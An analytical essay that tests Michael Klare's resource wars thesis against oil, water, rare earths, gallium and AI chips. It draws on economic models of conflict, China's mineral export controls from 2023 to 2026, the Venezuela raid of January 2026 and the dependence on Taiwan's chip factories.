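# Michael Klare's resource wars thesis and the rivalry over AI chips, minerals and energy

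## What does Klare's resource wars thesis say, and how well has it held up?

The resource wars thesis is that rising demand for limited vital materials, many of them in disputed places, makes armed conflict over them more likely. Michael Klare, an American scholar of peace and security studies, proposed it in 2001 in his book *Resource Wars* and an article in *Foreign Affairs* magazine. His main examples were oil and water, followed by timber and diamonds, and in *The Race for What's Left* (2012) he extended the argument to more minerals. Other writers have since applied his reasoning to the inputs of artificial intelligence: the metals in electronic parts, the advanced processors that train AI models, and the electricity that runs them. Whether it holds for these inputs depends a good deal on how well it has held up for oil, the material Klare wrote most about and the one with the longest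 record.

### From rising demand to armed conflict

Klare wanted to explain war after the Soviet collapse, and he found the popular explanations, ancient hatreds and clashing civilisations, unconvincing. *The New Geography of Conflict* (Klare, 2001), his article in *Foreign Affairs*, starts in October 1999, when the US Defense Department moved command of American forces in Central Asia from its Pacific headquarters to Central Command, whose main job was to protect the flow of Persian Gulf oil. The change made no headlines, but Klare read it as a sign that military planners had begun to set their priorities by oil and gas rather than ideology.

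Klare argues that demand for resources rises as populations grow, people consume more each, and industry spreads to countries that had little of it. In *Resource Wars*, a May 2001 talk at the Carnegie Council in New York that shared his book's title, Klare (2001) said that water, oil and mineral use was growing two or three times as fast as population. In his account, supply cannot keep up, so shortages recur and buyers compete harder for what remains. This could become more than an economic problem because many deposits lie in politically volatile places. At the time, the five states around the Caspian Sea had not agreed how to divide its seabed, seven states claimed all or part of the South China Sea, and by his count about four-fifths of the world's known oil lay in contested or unstable areas.

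The last link is political. Klare calls it securitisation, which means that a government treats a matter such as access to oil as vital to national security, and so as something it may protect by force. His main example is the Carter Doctrine, President Jimmy Carter's declaration in January 1980 that the United States would repel any hostile attempt to cut off Persian Gulf oil, by military force if necessary. Ronald Reagan invoked the doctrine to put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag during the Iran-Iraq war, George H. W. Bush to fight Iraq in 1991, and Bill Clinton to carry out a large build-up of forces in the Gulf.

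Klare hedged his thesis more than his title suggests. In the article, he grants that markets can relieve "most of the increased pressures" on supply, because higher prices make it worthwhile to develop new techniques and exploit remote deposits. He expected trouble from the pressures that remained, and in countries too poor to buy the alternatives. He also grants that resources are seldom the only cause of a conflict. Israel and Syria, for example, dispute the Golan Heights partly because some of the Jordan's sources lie there, and partly over sovereignty since the 1967 war. In the Carnegie Council talk, Klare said that the logic of securitisation worried him most, "not scarcity per se". He feared that officials who treat a supply problem as a military one will use force too early.

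Klare's book states the thesis more boldly. Matthew's 2002 review, *Oil and war do mix*, quotes its closing pages, where Klare predicts that resource wars will become "the most distinctive feature of the global security environment". This prediction is hard to reconcile with the hedged version. If markets relieve most of the pressure, the prediction depends almost entirely on how governments think about oil, which can change much faster than geology.

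Taken apart, the argument needs four conditions:

1. Demand for the material outruns supply.
2. The source lies in a disputed or unstable place.
3. Governments call access to it a vital interest.
4. Seizing the source would secure the supply.

Klare argues for the first three at length, but he mostly assumes that conquest would secure the resources, and critics challenged that assumption early. Matthew lists scholars who held that states can almost always find a substitute, or buy what they need, for less than a war costs, and complains that Klare gave such counter-arguments virtually no consideration. An article in Good Authority, a political science site, traces the belief in oil wars to the same assumption, that a country profits from foreign oil fields just as it does from its own.

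### When does scarcity make war more tempting?

An earlier step in the chain also has a gap, because scarcity does not necessarily make a material more attractive to steal. As the material runs down, there is less of it to take, but each remaining unit costs more. Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one per cent.

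Scarcity can raise or lower the total value of a material, depending on how easily buyers can switch to something else. If the elasticity is constant at σ, the price varies as Q^(−1/σ), where Q is the quantity, and the total value varies as Q^(1−1/σ). Suppose the supply falls by 10 per cent. With σ = 0.5, buyers can hardly do without the material, so the price rises by about 23 per cent and the remaining stock is worth about 11 per cent more than the whole was before. With σ = 2, buyers switch easily, so the price rises by only about 5 per cent and the remaining stock is worth about 5 per cent less than the whole was before.

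Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues built a model of war on this fact in *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (2011, published in a journal in 2012). A country without the resource buys it from a country that has it. In every period, the buyer can also arm and invade. If it does, it captures a share of the remaining stock that increases with its arms, and the fighting destroys the rest. When demand is inelastic (σ below 1), the buyer spends more on the resource as the stock shrinks, and its incentive to invade grows. When demand is elastic, that incentive weakens over time.

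In the model, the firms that own the deposits are small and take prices as given, so none of them considers that its own extraction brings war closer. Once they expect an invasion, they extract even faster because they will lose whatever they leave in the ground, and the faster depletion brings the invasion forward. The paper calls this the unravelling of peace. If there is no limit on the speed of extraction, war comes in the first period or never. A government that takes control of prices and output can sometimes prevent war by slowing extraction, but it can also provoke one. Because it cannot commit to offering good terms in future, the buyer has to keep arming to secure them, and may prefer to fight once rather than arm forever.

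Klare's intuition has a plausible mechanism behind it, but the effect may be weak for oil. The estimates that Acemoglu and colleagues cite put the short-run elasticity of demand between 0.01 and 0.1, and the long-run elasticity higher but still below 1. The long-run figure seems the relevant one for a war of conquest, because a conqueror has to hold an oil field for years to profit from it. If that figure is close to 1, scarcity adds little to the value of the oil. At an elasticity of 0.8, for example, a 10 per cent cut in supply raises the total value of the remaining oil by less than 3 per cent. An elasticity that stays below 1 at every price also implies that no substitute ever becomes good enough to cap the price, which is a strong assumption about oil now that electric cars exist.

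Even with inelastic demand, the model predicts permanent peace if the largest share of the stock that an attacker could capture falls below a certain threshold. Its prediction of war therefore depends on the assumption that seizing a resource secures its supply.

The assumption of inelastic demand held in the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), when Chile fought Bolivia and Peru for the nitrate and guano of the Atacama desert, which were used to make fertiliser and explosives. British farmers, among the main customers, were reluctant to switch to other fertilisers when the price rose. Chile won, kept the deposits, and for decades drew about half of its government revenue from nitrates. A resource war can therefore be profitable, though this may not be true of a war over oil.

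### The evidence on oil and water

The best statistical evidence for Klare's thesis comes from Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, in *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015). They studied pairs of neighbouring countries in the decades after the Second World War, comparing how often each pair fought with how far each country's oil lay from the other's territory. Conflict was more likely where one of the two had oil, and more likely still where that oil lay close to the border. This fits the idea that seizure has to be feasible, since an army can reach and hold a field just over the border far more easily than one a thousand kilometres inland.

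But most armed disputes between states are small, and a correlation doesn't show whether states fought for oil or only fought where oil was. Emily Meierding, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tried to distinguish these cases in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020). She examined almost a century of conflicts in territories that held oil or gas and asked what the governments involved wanted.

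In her concluding chapter, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, she reports finding no "classic oil wars", meaning wars that states start to seize oil. She found one "oil gambit", Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which Saddam Hussein launched believing that the United States meant to overthrow him and after trying every other way to raise oil revenue. She also found a few "oil campaigns" within wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the German and Japanese drives for oil in the Second World War, and fewer than twenty "oil spats", minor clashes that did not escalate.

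The count depends partly on how "resource war" is defined. A looser definition would include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which Acemoglu and colleagues treat as caused by the dispute over the Rumaila oil field. Even then, there has been only one such war in about a century over oil, the most valuable commodity in world trade, so the prediction that resource wars would become the defining feature of world security looks poor.

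Meierding (2026), in *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, attributes the rarity of wars for oil to four deterrents. Invasion wrecks wells and pipelines, which are expensive and easy to damage. Occupation invites sabotage and armed resistance from people who regard the oil as theirs. Other countries may punish the conqueror with diplomatic censure, sanctions or military force, as when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Finally, oil production needs a lot of outside capital, and companies withhold it when they can't tell who will lawfully own a field in ten years. In terms of the economic model, a conqueror ends up with a small share of the resource it attacked.

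Timing also partly explains why nitrate differed from oil. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, Meierding accepts that states fought imperial wars for gold, spices, salt and iron. By about 1912, when oil had become valuable enough to fight for, nationalism had made foreign rule harder to sustain and norms against conquest were forming. States could also buy oil on a world market, which has worked well for most countries most of the time.

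Water, the other resource Klare expected states to fight over, has a similar record. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities* cites a count by the geographer Aaron Wolf, who found no wars over water between 1918 and 1994 and only seven skirmishes.

Oil has still played a part in some wars, as Meierding acknowledges. States have fought to protect shipping routes and to stop a rival from gaining control of too much of the world's oil, which she gives as a motive for the American-led war of 1991. That second motive reflects the Carter Doctrine. Klare's thesis holds up much better as a claim that governments use force to keep oil moving, or to keep it out of a rival's hands, than as a claim that they use force to take it. Meierding's test is aimed at conquest, so it only partly applies to his securitisation argument. Within producing countries, however, rebels and governments have certainly fought over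 diamonds and mines.

### The forecast of 2001

Klare expected shortages partly because the US Department of Energy projected that world oil consumption would rise from about 77 million barrels a day in 2000 to 110 million in 2020, an increase of 43 per cent. The world would burn some 670 billion barrels over those twenty years, about two-thirds of known reserves.

Oil demand rose a lot, but the forecast was too high, though not absurdly so. By the International Energy Agency's figures, demand reached roughly 100 million barrels a day in 2019, having risen by about seven-tenths of the predicted amount, before the pandemic cut it to roughly 91 million in 2020. That year is an unfair test of any forecast, but demand was still only about 104 million in 2025.

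The supply side of the argument did much worse. The world burned more than 600 billion barrels of oil over those two decades, yet reserves grew. BP's annual review put proved reserves at about 1.7 trillion barrels at the end of 2020, partly because the count now included heavy crude from Canada and Venezuela. American shale added a source that hardly anyone had expected in 2001. In *Klare, Michael T. Resource Wars*, a review published the same year as the book, Zitrin (2001) drew on the energy analyst Robert Manning to point out a long history of failed shortage forecasts, and thought a glut possible. He also reported that oilmen jokingly called a dry hole "a South China Sea".

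The 2000s tested the thesis about as well as any period is likely to. If scarcity drove wars of conquest for oil, some sign of it should have appeared as prices climbed through the decade and passed $145 a barrel in 2008. Meierding argues that states avoided such wars at that price, just as they had when a barrel cost less than ten dollars.

### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Within hours President Trump said the United States would "take back the oil" and American companies would spend billions on Venezuela's fields. The administration later said it would manage the country's oil sales indefinitely. Venezuela claims the world's largest oil reserves, 303 billion barrels. A great power had used force in an unstable oil state and named oil as a reason,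 a motive American governments usually deny.

In *Take the Oil*, an article published in *The Nation* four days after the raid, Klare (2026) attributes Trump's plan to nostalgia for the 1950s and 1960s, when American companies controlled most of the world's richest fields. He does not cite scarcity as a cause or claim that the raid vindicates his thesis. He notes that electric vehicles are expected to hold demand roughly flat, that oil stood at $60 a barrel, and that the big companies were in no hurry to expand. Most of Venezuela's untapped oil is extra-heavy crude, which is costly to extract and process. One consultancy estimates that adding half a million barrels a day would take around two years and $10 billion. The wider market was also heading for surplus. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, cited International Energy Agency projections that supply would grow by 2.4 million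 barrels a day in 2026 and demand by 860,000.

There is a fair case that oil was not the main motive. Meierding says the administration also wanted to remove a leader it considered illegitimate, display American power, put pressure on Cuba, reduce migration and push rivals out of the western hemisphere. She thinks no other target served so many of these aims at once. The political economist Adam Hanieh (2026), in *Venezuela’s Oil in the Grip of US Empire*, also warns against taking Trump's talk of oil at face value.

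*The Trump Corollary*, a 2026 essay from the Brazilian Center for International Relations, takes the opposite view. It presents the raid as the first test of a policy of using military power to secure energy and minerals, largely for the benefit of big technology companies, and points out that Maduro's successor, Delcy Rodríguez, soon opened oil and mining to foreign investors. The essay gives better evidence of who gained from the raid than of why it happened. Most of the minerals agreements it lists were with countries that had not been invaded, including Argentina, Chile and Peru, which suggests that Washington could get such agreements without force. But the president who ordered the raid repeatedly mentioned oil, so it was probably one real motive among several.

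The way the raid was carried out suggests that it was not a simple conquest. Meierding observes that it left the oil industry undamaged and stationed no troops in the country, so it avoided most of the problems of invasion and occupation, and that American power made foreign protest harmless. The remaining obstacle was investment, since restoring the output of twenty years earlier would cost an estimated $100 billion over a decade. ConocoPhillips called it premature to speculate about investing, and the head of Exxon Mobil had said before the raid that Venezuela had expropriated the company twice. The first $500 million of oil revenue went to an account in Qatar under American supervision, but by early February about two-thirds of it had gone back to banks in Venezuela, according to a 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

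Of the four conditions, Venezuela met the two about instability and vital interest. Demand was not outrunning supply, and it was doubtful that control would secure much oil. The raid happened anyway, which counts against the version of the thesis based on scarcity and somewhat supports what Klare told the Carnegie Council, that the danger lay in how governments think. Meierding, who calls the raid a possible outlier to her own theory, ends up close to him on this point. She expects more attempts if leaders come to believe that conquering resources is worthwhile, however strong the evidence that it is not.

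## Is the contest over rare earths and gallium a resource war?

In *The Race for What's Left*, Klare argues that the easy deposits of almost every useful material are running out, which pushes companies and governments towards the Arctic, the deep sea and dangerous countries. The Christian Science Monitor's April 2012 review of the book quotes his forecast of "pervasive, unprecedented resource scarcity" in copper, zinc, nickel and titanium as well as fuels.

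The reviewer's first example from the book is rare earths, seventeen metals that are fairly common in the earth's crust but hard to separate, and that are used mainly in strong magnets. China supplied at least 95 per cent of them, and in 2010 it reportedly stopped selling them to Japan. This is an awkward example of scarcity, because a government had interrupted the supply while other countries had plenty of the metals in the ground.

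Klare came closer to this point in May 2021, in a TomDispatch article that Responsible Statecraft republished as *The post-petroleum resource race and what to make of it*. The article covers the minerals in wind turbines and electric cars and does not discuss AI. Klare warns that a few countries dominate production of these minerals, and that China processes nearly 90 per cent of rare earths and about 65 per cent of cobalt, much of it mined in other countries. He can imagine nations fighting over such minerals "just as they once fought over oil". Yet he concludes that Washington and Beijing have little choice but to work together on new mines, substitutes and recycling, which makes the article much less fatalistic than the titles of his books.

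### Why processing is the bottleneck

A rare-earth plant dissolves concentrated ore in acid, producing a solution of a dozen or more of the metals. They react almost identically, so no single step can isolate one. The plant mixes the solution with an organic liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour, lets the two liquids settle, and repeats. If each pass improves the ratio between two neighbouring metals by a factor of 1.5, turning an even mixture into two products, each 99.9 per cent pure, takes at least 34 passes. The ratio has to differ by a factor of about a million between the two ends of the line, and 1.5³⁴ is roughly a million. Real plants separate many metals in series and often need hundreds of tanks and a way to dispose of toxic waste.

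China has about 90 per cent of the world's rare earth refining capacity and more than 60 per cent of mining, according to *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed* (2026), an article on the news site Mining.com. Geology explains only part of this. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, puts China's reserves at 44 million tonnes and Brazil's at 21 million. Yet Brazil is not among the four largest producers. The United States ranks second, producing 51,000 tonnes in 2025 against China's 270,000. China has also protected its lead in refining by banning exports of the technology in 2023.

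The supply of gallium, which is used in some semiconductors and power electronics, depends even less on who owns the ore. Aluminium refiners dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, and traces of gallium build up in the liquid as it circulates. A refinery with the right equipment can recover them. But refineries earn nearly all their money from alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so a high gallium price can lead them to install that equipment but not to process more bauxite.

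The US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2026) attributes 99 per cent of the world's production of primary low-purity gallium to China. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016 but could in principle resume it. The survey lists new projects in Kazakhstan, Australia, Canada, Greece and South Korea.

AI chips, the processors built for AI calculations, consist mainly of silicon. The controlled metals matter more in the equipment around them. Gallium compounds are used in power supplies and lasers, and rare-earth magnets in hard drives and fans. Yttrium, a rare earth, protects the inside of chipmaking machines. Indium, another metal whose supply China dominates, may be the most closely tied to AI. In *Indium* (2026), the US Geological Survey expects AI to raise demand for chip materials made from the metal, and describes its use in the lasers and light detectors that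 send and receive data over optical fibre.

Even so, AI's largest mineral needs may lie outside electronics. In *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, an article from the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue that data centres will change mineral demand mainly through power infrastructure and electrical equipment, with processing capacity as a further constraint. This seems plausible, because transformers and cables require large amounts of metal. It also weakens the link between AI and China's best-known controls, since many countries mine copper, so no single government can cut off the supply.

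### Japan in 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku islands, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain. Within weeks, Japanese importers reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped, though Beijing never announced an embargo.

China's motive is still in doubt. Writing that November in *Gray Gold*, Collins and Erickson (2010) thought that China mainly wanted to supply its own manufacturers and induce foreign ones to move production and technology to China. They accepted that there had been an embargo and thought it was partly an effort to influence Japan, but they considered this a lesser aim. Beijing had made its big cut in export quotas in July, before the collision, and exporters had used only 53 per cent of the previous year's quota. In 2013 the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston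 questioned the embargo itself, noting that Japanese port records showed no uniform drop in imports after it supposedly began.

Whatever the motive, buyers were badly exposed. Collins and Erickson report that the price of lanthanum rose by about 700 per cent within a year for makers of oil-refinery catalysts. They used so little of it that they raised their own prices by only about 5 per cent, but they couldn't make the catalyst without it. Demand was therefore very inelastic in the short run. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a material with inelastic demand becomes more tempting to seize as it grows scarcer.

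Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who had advised the Pentagon on rare earths, concluded in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) that China's leverage had faded even though it still produced most of the world's rare earths. Investors were already backing the Mount Weld mine in Australia and the reopening of Mountain Pass in California, and both added supply. Chinese exporters got around the export quotas by smuggling and by shipping alloys that the rules did not cover. Refiners found they could use less lanthanum, and magnet makers cut their use of dysprosium, the scarce rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat. Prices peaked in 2011 and then fell sharply.

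The recovery was only partial. The market ended the shortage, but it then undid much of the new industry that the shortage had encouraged. Low prices helped to bankrupt Molycorp, the owner of Mountain Pass, in 2015, and China kept its hold on the separation of the heavier rare earths.

### The controls of 2023 to 2026

China again restricted mineral exports after the United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. From 1 August 2023, it required a licence to export gallium or germanium, which is used in optical fibre. Every shipment needed a committed end user, so foreign traders could not easily rebuild their stocks. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2025).

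In December 2024, just after Washington widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. In October it added five more and claimed authority over goods made abroad. In *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, Baskaran (2025) called these rules China's strictest yet because they covered products with even a trace of Chinese material.

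Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October rules and the gallium ban for a year. According to the White House, as reported by Fortune (2025), it also agreed to issue general licences for several of the minerals and to end its investigations of American semiconductor companies. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended a new rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had used its metals to win relief from an American technology restriction, but the deal did not cover the main controls on AI chips.

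The licences of April 2025 continued to restrict exports. BMI, a research firm cited in The Northern Miner's *China's rare earths lead seen lasting post-summit* (2026), found that China's yttrium exports were at 42 per cent of their level before the controls, dysprosium at 41 per cent and terbium at 49 per cent. The price of yttrium had risen 15-fold. These yttrium figures roughly imply a price elasticity of demand of about 0.3, and mean that the reduced exports were worth about six times as much as exports before the controls. Buyers were also running down stocks and some were probably panicking, so the true elasticity is uncertain. Still, a government that reasoned like the buyer in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues would have had more reason to invade in 2026 than in 2024, but no government did.

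During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China promised to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about its limits on selling processing equipment, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The fact sheet does not mention chip controls, and China's own summary left out rare earths. Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026), a Reuters report, took the fact sheet's wording as a tacit admission that the licensing system was permanent, and noted that Chinese exports of indium to the United States had fallen by 77 per cent in the fourteen months after controls began in February 2025. The fall threatened Coherent, a large maker of optical parts for AI data centres, whose chief executive travelled with Trump.

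The cycle of restrictions and truces has since repeated. On 8 June, Washington added companies to its list of those it links to the Chinese military. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* reports that two weeks later Beijing restricted exports to ten American entities, including the rare-earth firms MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The two governments extended the truce in September. A new American rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) described rare-earth shipments as still far below their earlier level.

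China has kept its concessions short. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives 10 January 2027 as the new end date for the pause on the October rules, which is also the day the truce expires. The pause on the gallium ban lasts until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that sales of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users remain illegal. The main controls therefore stand as follows:

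| Chinese measure | Start | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, including goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

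An American manufacturer can therefore buy Chinese gallium for civilian use, but only with Beijing's permission. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, said in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has paused some restrictions aimed at the United States but kept the system that makes them possible.

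### Control of a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe this contest better in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observe that trade and financial networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever is already large. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Weaponised interdependence means using such a position to coerce others. Their main cases concern American power over bank messaging and the internet.

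China's refineries are a hub of this kind. Its licensing system lets the government learn who will use the metal and for what, because applicants have to say so, and then refuse the sale. China's claim to control goods made abroad closely resembles the American rules that stop foreign factories from selling certain chips to China.

If the resource wars thesis is right, power comes from controlling mineral deposits, and we should expect soldiers near them. In Farrell and Newman's account, power comes from controlling refineries and licensing offices, and we should expect sudden exemptions when two governments strike a deal. The record since 2023 fits their account much better. However, a bank-messaging network is hard to copy because its value lies in everyone using it, whereas a determined government can pay for a refinery. China's leverage should therefore shrink each time China uses it,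 as Gholz found.

Washington is putting $400 million into MP Materials and $1.6 billion into USA Rare Earth, according to The Northern Miner. Both companies appeared on Beijing's June list. China could also hurt these projects by relaxing its export controls. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) reports industry fears that renewed Chinese exports would threaten billions of dollars of American public money in mines and plants outside China. Molycorp's bankruptcy suggests that the fear is reasonable. The new industry probably needs subsidies or guaranteed prices that outlast the crisis, and until it has them, China's leverage may fade more slowly than it did after 2010.

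### Greenland, stockpiles and Congo

Greenland provides stronger evidence for the thesis than the dispute over export licences. The island, a self-governing territory of Denmark, has large rare-earth deposits, and in January 2025 Trump refused to rule out taking it by force. Mike Waltz, his incoming national security adviser, said the matter was partly about critical minerals, the raw materials that governments consider essential and vulnerable to supply disruption. A year later, Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force.

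Minerals were mainly a justification for Trump's pursuit of Greenland, and an inconsistent one. In December 2025 he said that the United States needed the island for security, not minerals. Greenland had no working rare-earth mine, its government was open to American investment, and owning the island would not have provided a separation plant. But the episode supports Klare's worry about securitisation, because a president treated access to territory with minerals as something he might settle by force against an ally.

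Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals for American manufacturers, is a clearer case of minerals as a cause. The Trump administration announced it in February 2026 with a loan of about $10 billion from the government's Export-Import Bank and nearly $2 billion of private money. The government was already buying minerals for defence. The US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026) lists planned purchases for 2025 that include 450 tons of magnet material. Officials have reason to call these supplies vital, since the US Geological Survey (2026) attributes more than an eighth of the American economy to industries that rely on minerals. But a stockpile makes a cut-off less damaging, which weakens the case for war.

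People are fighting and dying around mines in eastern Congo. The region produces coltan, the ore of tantalum, a metal used in small capacitors in phones and servers. In 2024 the Rwandan-backed M23 rebels captured Rubaya, a mining area that supplies roughly 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. United Nations investigators estimated that the group raised about $800,000 a month there by taxing production and trade.

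The money mainly funds a war that has other causes. M23 first rebelled in 2012 and resumed fighting in late 2021, more than two years before it held Rubaya. The conflict goes back to the aftermath of the 1994 Rwandan genocide and to disputes over land, citizenship and Rwanda's security. But the prospect of mineral revenue can also draw fighters to a particular place. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra found in *On the Origins of the State* (2020) that when the price of coltan soared in 2000, armed groups in eastern Congo settled at coltan mines and taxed them, because the ore is bulky and hard to hide.

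### The four conditions

Rare earths and gallium plainly meet one condition for a resource war, because governments call access to them a vital interest. Demand has also exceeded supply, at least for yttrium, but Chinese officials can end that shortage by approving more licences. The condition that deposits lie in disputed places is met in Congo and parts of Myanmar, but hardly in China, Australia, Brazil and the United States.

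Seizure would not secure the supply, and this is where the reasoning fails most clearly. An army that captured a bauxite mine would have no gallium, and one that captured a rare-earth mine would still need somewhere to separate the ore. It would have to invade China, a nuclear power, to take the refineries, and then run complex chemical plants without the engineers who know them. The gain would also be small, since the world's 2024 gallium output, about 760 tonnes, was worth some $320 million at that October's Chinese price. The deterrents that Meierding found for oil, such as wrecked equipment and reluctant investors, apply even more strongly here.

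Armed groups that want revenue don't need refineries, because they can sell unprocessed ore. In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force in northern Myanmar, captured mines that supply China with heavy rare earths. It has since taxed the trade, and the ore still goes to Chinese refineries.

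## Would a state go to war to get AI chips?

If any input to AI could start the kind of war Klare described, it is probably chips, because the hardest step in making them takes place on disputed territory. Most of the fabs, or chip factories, that make the best processors are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and may try to take by force. A state that captured a rare-earth mine, by contrast, would still need a refinery to make much use of it.

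### Chips as the new oil

Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil* (*International Affairs*), prefer oil to nuclear technology as a model for thinking about chips and AI. As with oil, they point out, private companies develop chips and AI, demand comes from across the economy, and access is critical to national security. They use the comparison mainly to look for policies, such as international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips. Lo, in *Computer chips are the new oil*, a column in the *South China Morning Post*, goes further and calls Taiwan the new Saudi Arabia.

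This rather understates Taiwan's importance. Saudi Arabia pumps roughly a tenth of the world's oil in a normal year, while Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips that AI needs, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). (Logic chips calculate, while memory chips store data.) Nearly all of these come from one company, TSMC, which manufactures chips that other firms design. TSMC earned 75 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026). Taiwan's 90 per cent share depends on what counts as advanced. Using a wider definition that includes older processes, the research firm TrendForce put Taiwan's share of capacity in 2023 at 68 per cent, as the trade news site Evertiq reported.

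Chips are also harder than oil to replace quickly. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) explains that companies cannot easily stockpile them, and that a firm changing supplier has to alter its software and recertify its product. A 2021 industry study estimated that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost the chipmakers $42 billion in revenue and electronics manufacturers $490 billion. Demand is therefore very inelastic in the short run, and scarcity adds most to the temptation to seize a resource when demand for it is inelastic.

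### A shortage of factories

But people make chips rather than find them, so a shortage means that there are too few factories, or too few of one kind. The *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers three parts that can each hold up production: the logic chip, the stacks of fast memory beside it, and the packaging that joins them.

Consumers noticed the memory shortage in 2026 because AI data centres bought so much memory that phones and computers became more expensive. TSMC was also short of capacity. It warned in November that supply might fall short of demand for several quarters, according to a 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9. Silicon itself was not running out. Memory makers have long responded to shortages by building new factories and then faced a glut, most recently in 2022 and 2023.

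The 2021 study estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost at least $350 billion and take at least three years. The cost has surely risen since, but Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so money is probably not the main obstacle to ending the world's dependence on Taiwan.

A state with money still needs skill and time to build a chip industry. Shih Chin-Tay, a pioneer of Taiwan's industry, attributes its strength to sixty years of accumulated learning (Yu, 2026, *Six decades in the making*). The Trump administration wants American fabs to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, but Taiwan has called a shift on that scale impossible. As of May 2026, TSMC was running one of the six fabs it planned in Arizona. A state that can wait has good reason to build fabs instead of invading, but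 it will probably have to wait into the 2030s.

### What would an invader capture?

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that conquest had often paid, even in industrial countries. Nazi Germany, for example, got a great deal out of the factories of occupied western Europe. Stephen Brooks replied, in a 1999 article and then in *Producing Security* (2005), that this had changed in the most advanced economies. Companies there had spread production over many countries, so an invader would capture only part of the supply chain. The wealth of these economies had also come to depend on skilled people, who can leave or work badly. His argument does not apply to places whose wealth comes from resources in the ground.

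Chipmaking fits Brooks's argument almost perfectly. In 2022 Defense Priorities, a Washington research group that favours military restraint, called Taiwan's fabs a "hollow prize" for China. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and American firms supply much of the other equipment. The 2021 industry study counted at least fifty points in the supply chain that a single region dominates, most of them in the United States or allied countries. If those countries cut off supplies, the fabs could not run for long, and even if they did, they would soon fall behind.

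Making chips on a silicon wafer can take twelve weeks or more and as many as 700 steps, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan’s “Silicon Shield”* (2022). Small faults matter, so production depends heavily on skilled staff. In a chapter of Diamond, Ellis and Schell's *Silicon Triangle*, Kharis Templeman and Oriana Skylar Mastro argue that if China seized TSMC's fabs, it probably could not maintain the machines without engineers from the foreign firms that built them. They also doubt that customers would trust a TSMC under Chinese control. The machines might not survive an invasion either. A sudden shutdown can damage them badly enough to need months or years of repair, and Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*, mentions reports that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely.

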